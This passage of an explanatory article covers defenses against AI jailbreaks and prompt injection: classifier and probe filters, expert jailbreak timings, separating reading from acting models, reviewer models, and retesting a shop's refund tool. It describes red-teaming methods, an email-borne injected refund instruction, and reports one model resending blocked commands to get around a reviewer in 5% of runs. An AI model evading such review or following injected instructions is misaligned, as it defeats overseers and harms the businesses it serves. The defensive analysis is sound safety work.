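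The newest version replaces the small filter with a probe that uses the internal activity Claude already produces while writing. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate model. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the final decision combines both scores.

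Anthropic paid testers to try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. The table counts a bypass as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and as complete if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Version | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Complete bypasses | Real traffic refused |
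|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe and filter | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower running cost. If the older filters in this comparison cost as much to run as the 2025 originals, the newest version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

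Anthropic's false refusal rate fell from the 0.38% it published in 2025 to 0.05%, but most of that fall came from something other than the newest design, perhaps the choice of threshold. The older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did, so scientists may notice the filters more than the average suggests.

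Bypassing the filters now takes more effort, though how much more is uncertain. The four complete bypasses of the older filters took an average of 27 hours, and the one against the whole-exchange filter took 100. Nobody in the programme found a complete bypass of the newest version in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the only serious bypass took 30 hours. But one success in 198,000 attempts is too few to give a precise rate. The true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the 0.019 that Anthropic measured for the older filters.

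Bypasses may still exist when paid testers find none. Experts outside the programme found complete bypasses of the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

An ordinary company can copy part of this design by screening every message with a check that takes little compute, then running a better check on the messages it flags. The company can use a probe only if it has access to the model's internal activity, which usually means running an open-weight model itself.

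### How long the UK institute's experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts needed only 10 minutes for the earlier system, because a publicly known method worked. They had to develop a new method for the later one, which took more than seven hours.

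Other systems and subjects have improved much less. Davies reports that the time varied between providers from about 30 minutes to five hours, even for their latest models. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even though they had strong guardrails against other requests in the same category. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 comparison, also found large differences between providers. FAR.AI published it with a proposed minimum standard consisting only of safeguards that at least some developers already use.

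The institute's published 2026 results mostly concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

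Providers find it easier to guard a subject that has few harmless uses, and people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The six-hour result for cyberattacks in 2026 therefore does not mean that guardrails have weakened since the seven-hour result for biology.

An outsider might need much longer than the UK institute's experts. For one set of tests on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the experts unreleased prototypes, internal policies and models without some of their guardrails. It also let them see the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. But once someone publishes a method, anyone can use it in minutes. Automation may also shorten the search. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended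 systems.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to be a further improvement. It refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models, although half came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training. Four private testing firms with more access than ordinary users found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

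These improvements are real, but providers have concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks. The improvements do little to stop someone from using a false claim about a manager to get a refund from the shoe shop.

### Separating reading from acting

Some designers assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and try to limit the resulting harm. In one design, which Willison described in 2023, one model reads untrusted text and another can use tools.

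Suppose customers can request returns by email. A reading model with no tools processes each email and can pass on only an order number and one of five reasons for the return. Ordinary software checks that the order exists and belongs to the sender. A separate acting model receives the number and reason, but never the email. If the email contains a hidden instruction to refund a stranger's order, the reading model might follow it and pass on the wrong number, but the ownership check would reject it. The worst an attacker can easily do is give a false reason for returning their own order.

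The separation works only if the message between the two models is tightly restricted, because a free-form summary from the reading model could carry the attacker's instruction to the acting model.

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the same principle to more complicated tasks. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details from emails and documents when the program needs them. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted text, and checks each action against a policy. A planted instruction may corrupt a value, such as a date, but it can't add a step to the program.

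CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The loss would be greater in a product whose users often say things like "do whatever this email asks", because the plan then has to come from the untrusted text. A returns form with five reasons has the same drawback on a smaller scale, since a customer who wants to exchange only one boot of a pair will need an employee. Neither design prevents a false summary, which can do harm if a person relies on it.

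A company that can't accept these limits can have a separate model review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does this for certain commands. In tests where the reviewer had just blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, usually by sending a similar command again, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The reviewing model can make mistakes, so this protects less than taking away the permission.

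The review has to come before the action. OpenAI also runs a monitor alongside Astra that can pause a task when it detects a serious problem, but it acknowledges that harm can occur before the pause. If the shop relied on a monitor like this, the refund might leave its account before the task was paused.

### Retesting the cause

The testers and the shop should agree on the cause of the bypass before anyone starts a repair, so that the repair does more than block the reported wording. In this case, the cause is that the refund tool pays whenever the model calls it. The retest can then check the tool, regardless of what the model does.

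The most direct method is to assume the attack on the model has succeeded. The testers can replace the model in a test copy of the product with a simple program that always requests a refund, and check that no money moves without a manager's approval. They should test the voucher tool the same way, because it may have the same fault. They also need to confirm that the shop still pays refunds a manager has approved.

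If the repair was a new prompt, filter or model, the testers have no fixed rule to check and must repeat the attack. If the attack used to work once in ten tries, it must fail 29 times in a row to bring the chance of a false pass below 5%, assuming the tries are independent. This tests only one attack, so the testers also need to try new attacks.

A retest that only tries known jailbreaks and variations of them can miss others that work, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards show. The company repeated jailbreaks from earlier tests, tried systematic variations of them, and ran automated searches for new methods. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploit on its benchmark, but the searches found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI had to add more protections.

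The testers also need to examine the version that customers will use. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made several updates after the UK institute bypassed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The shop could have a similar problem if it repaired its test copy but left the old refund tool running on its website.
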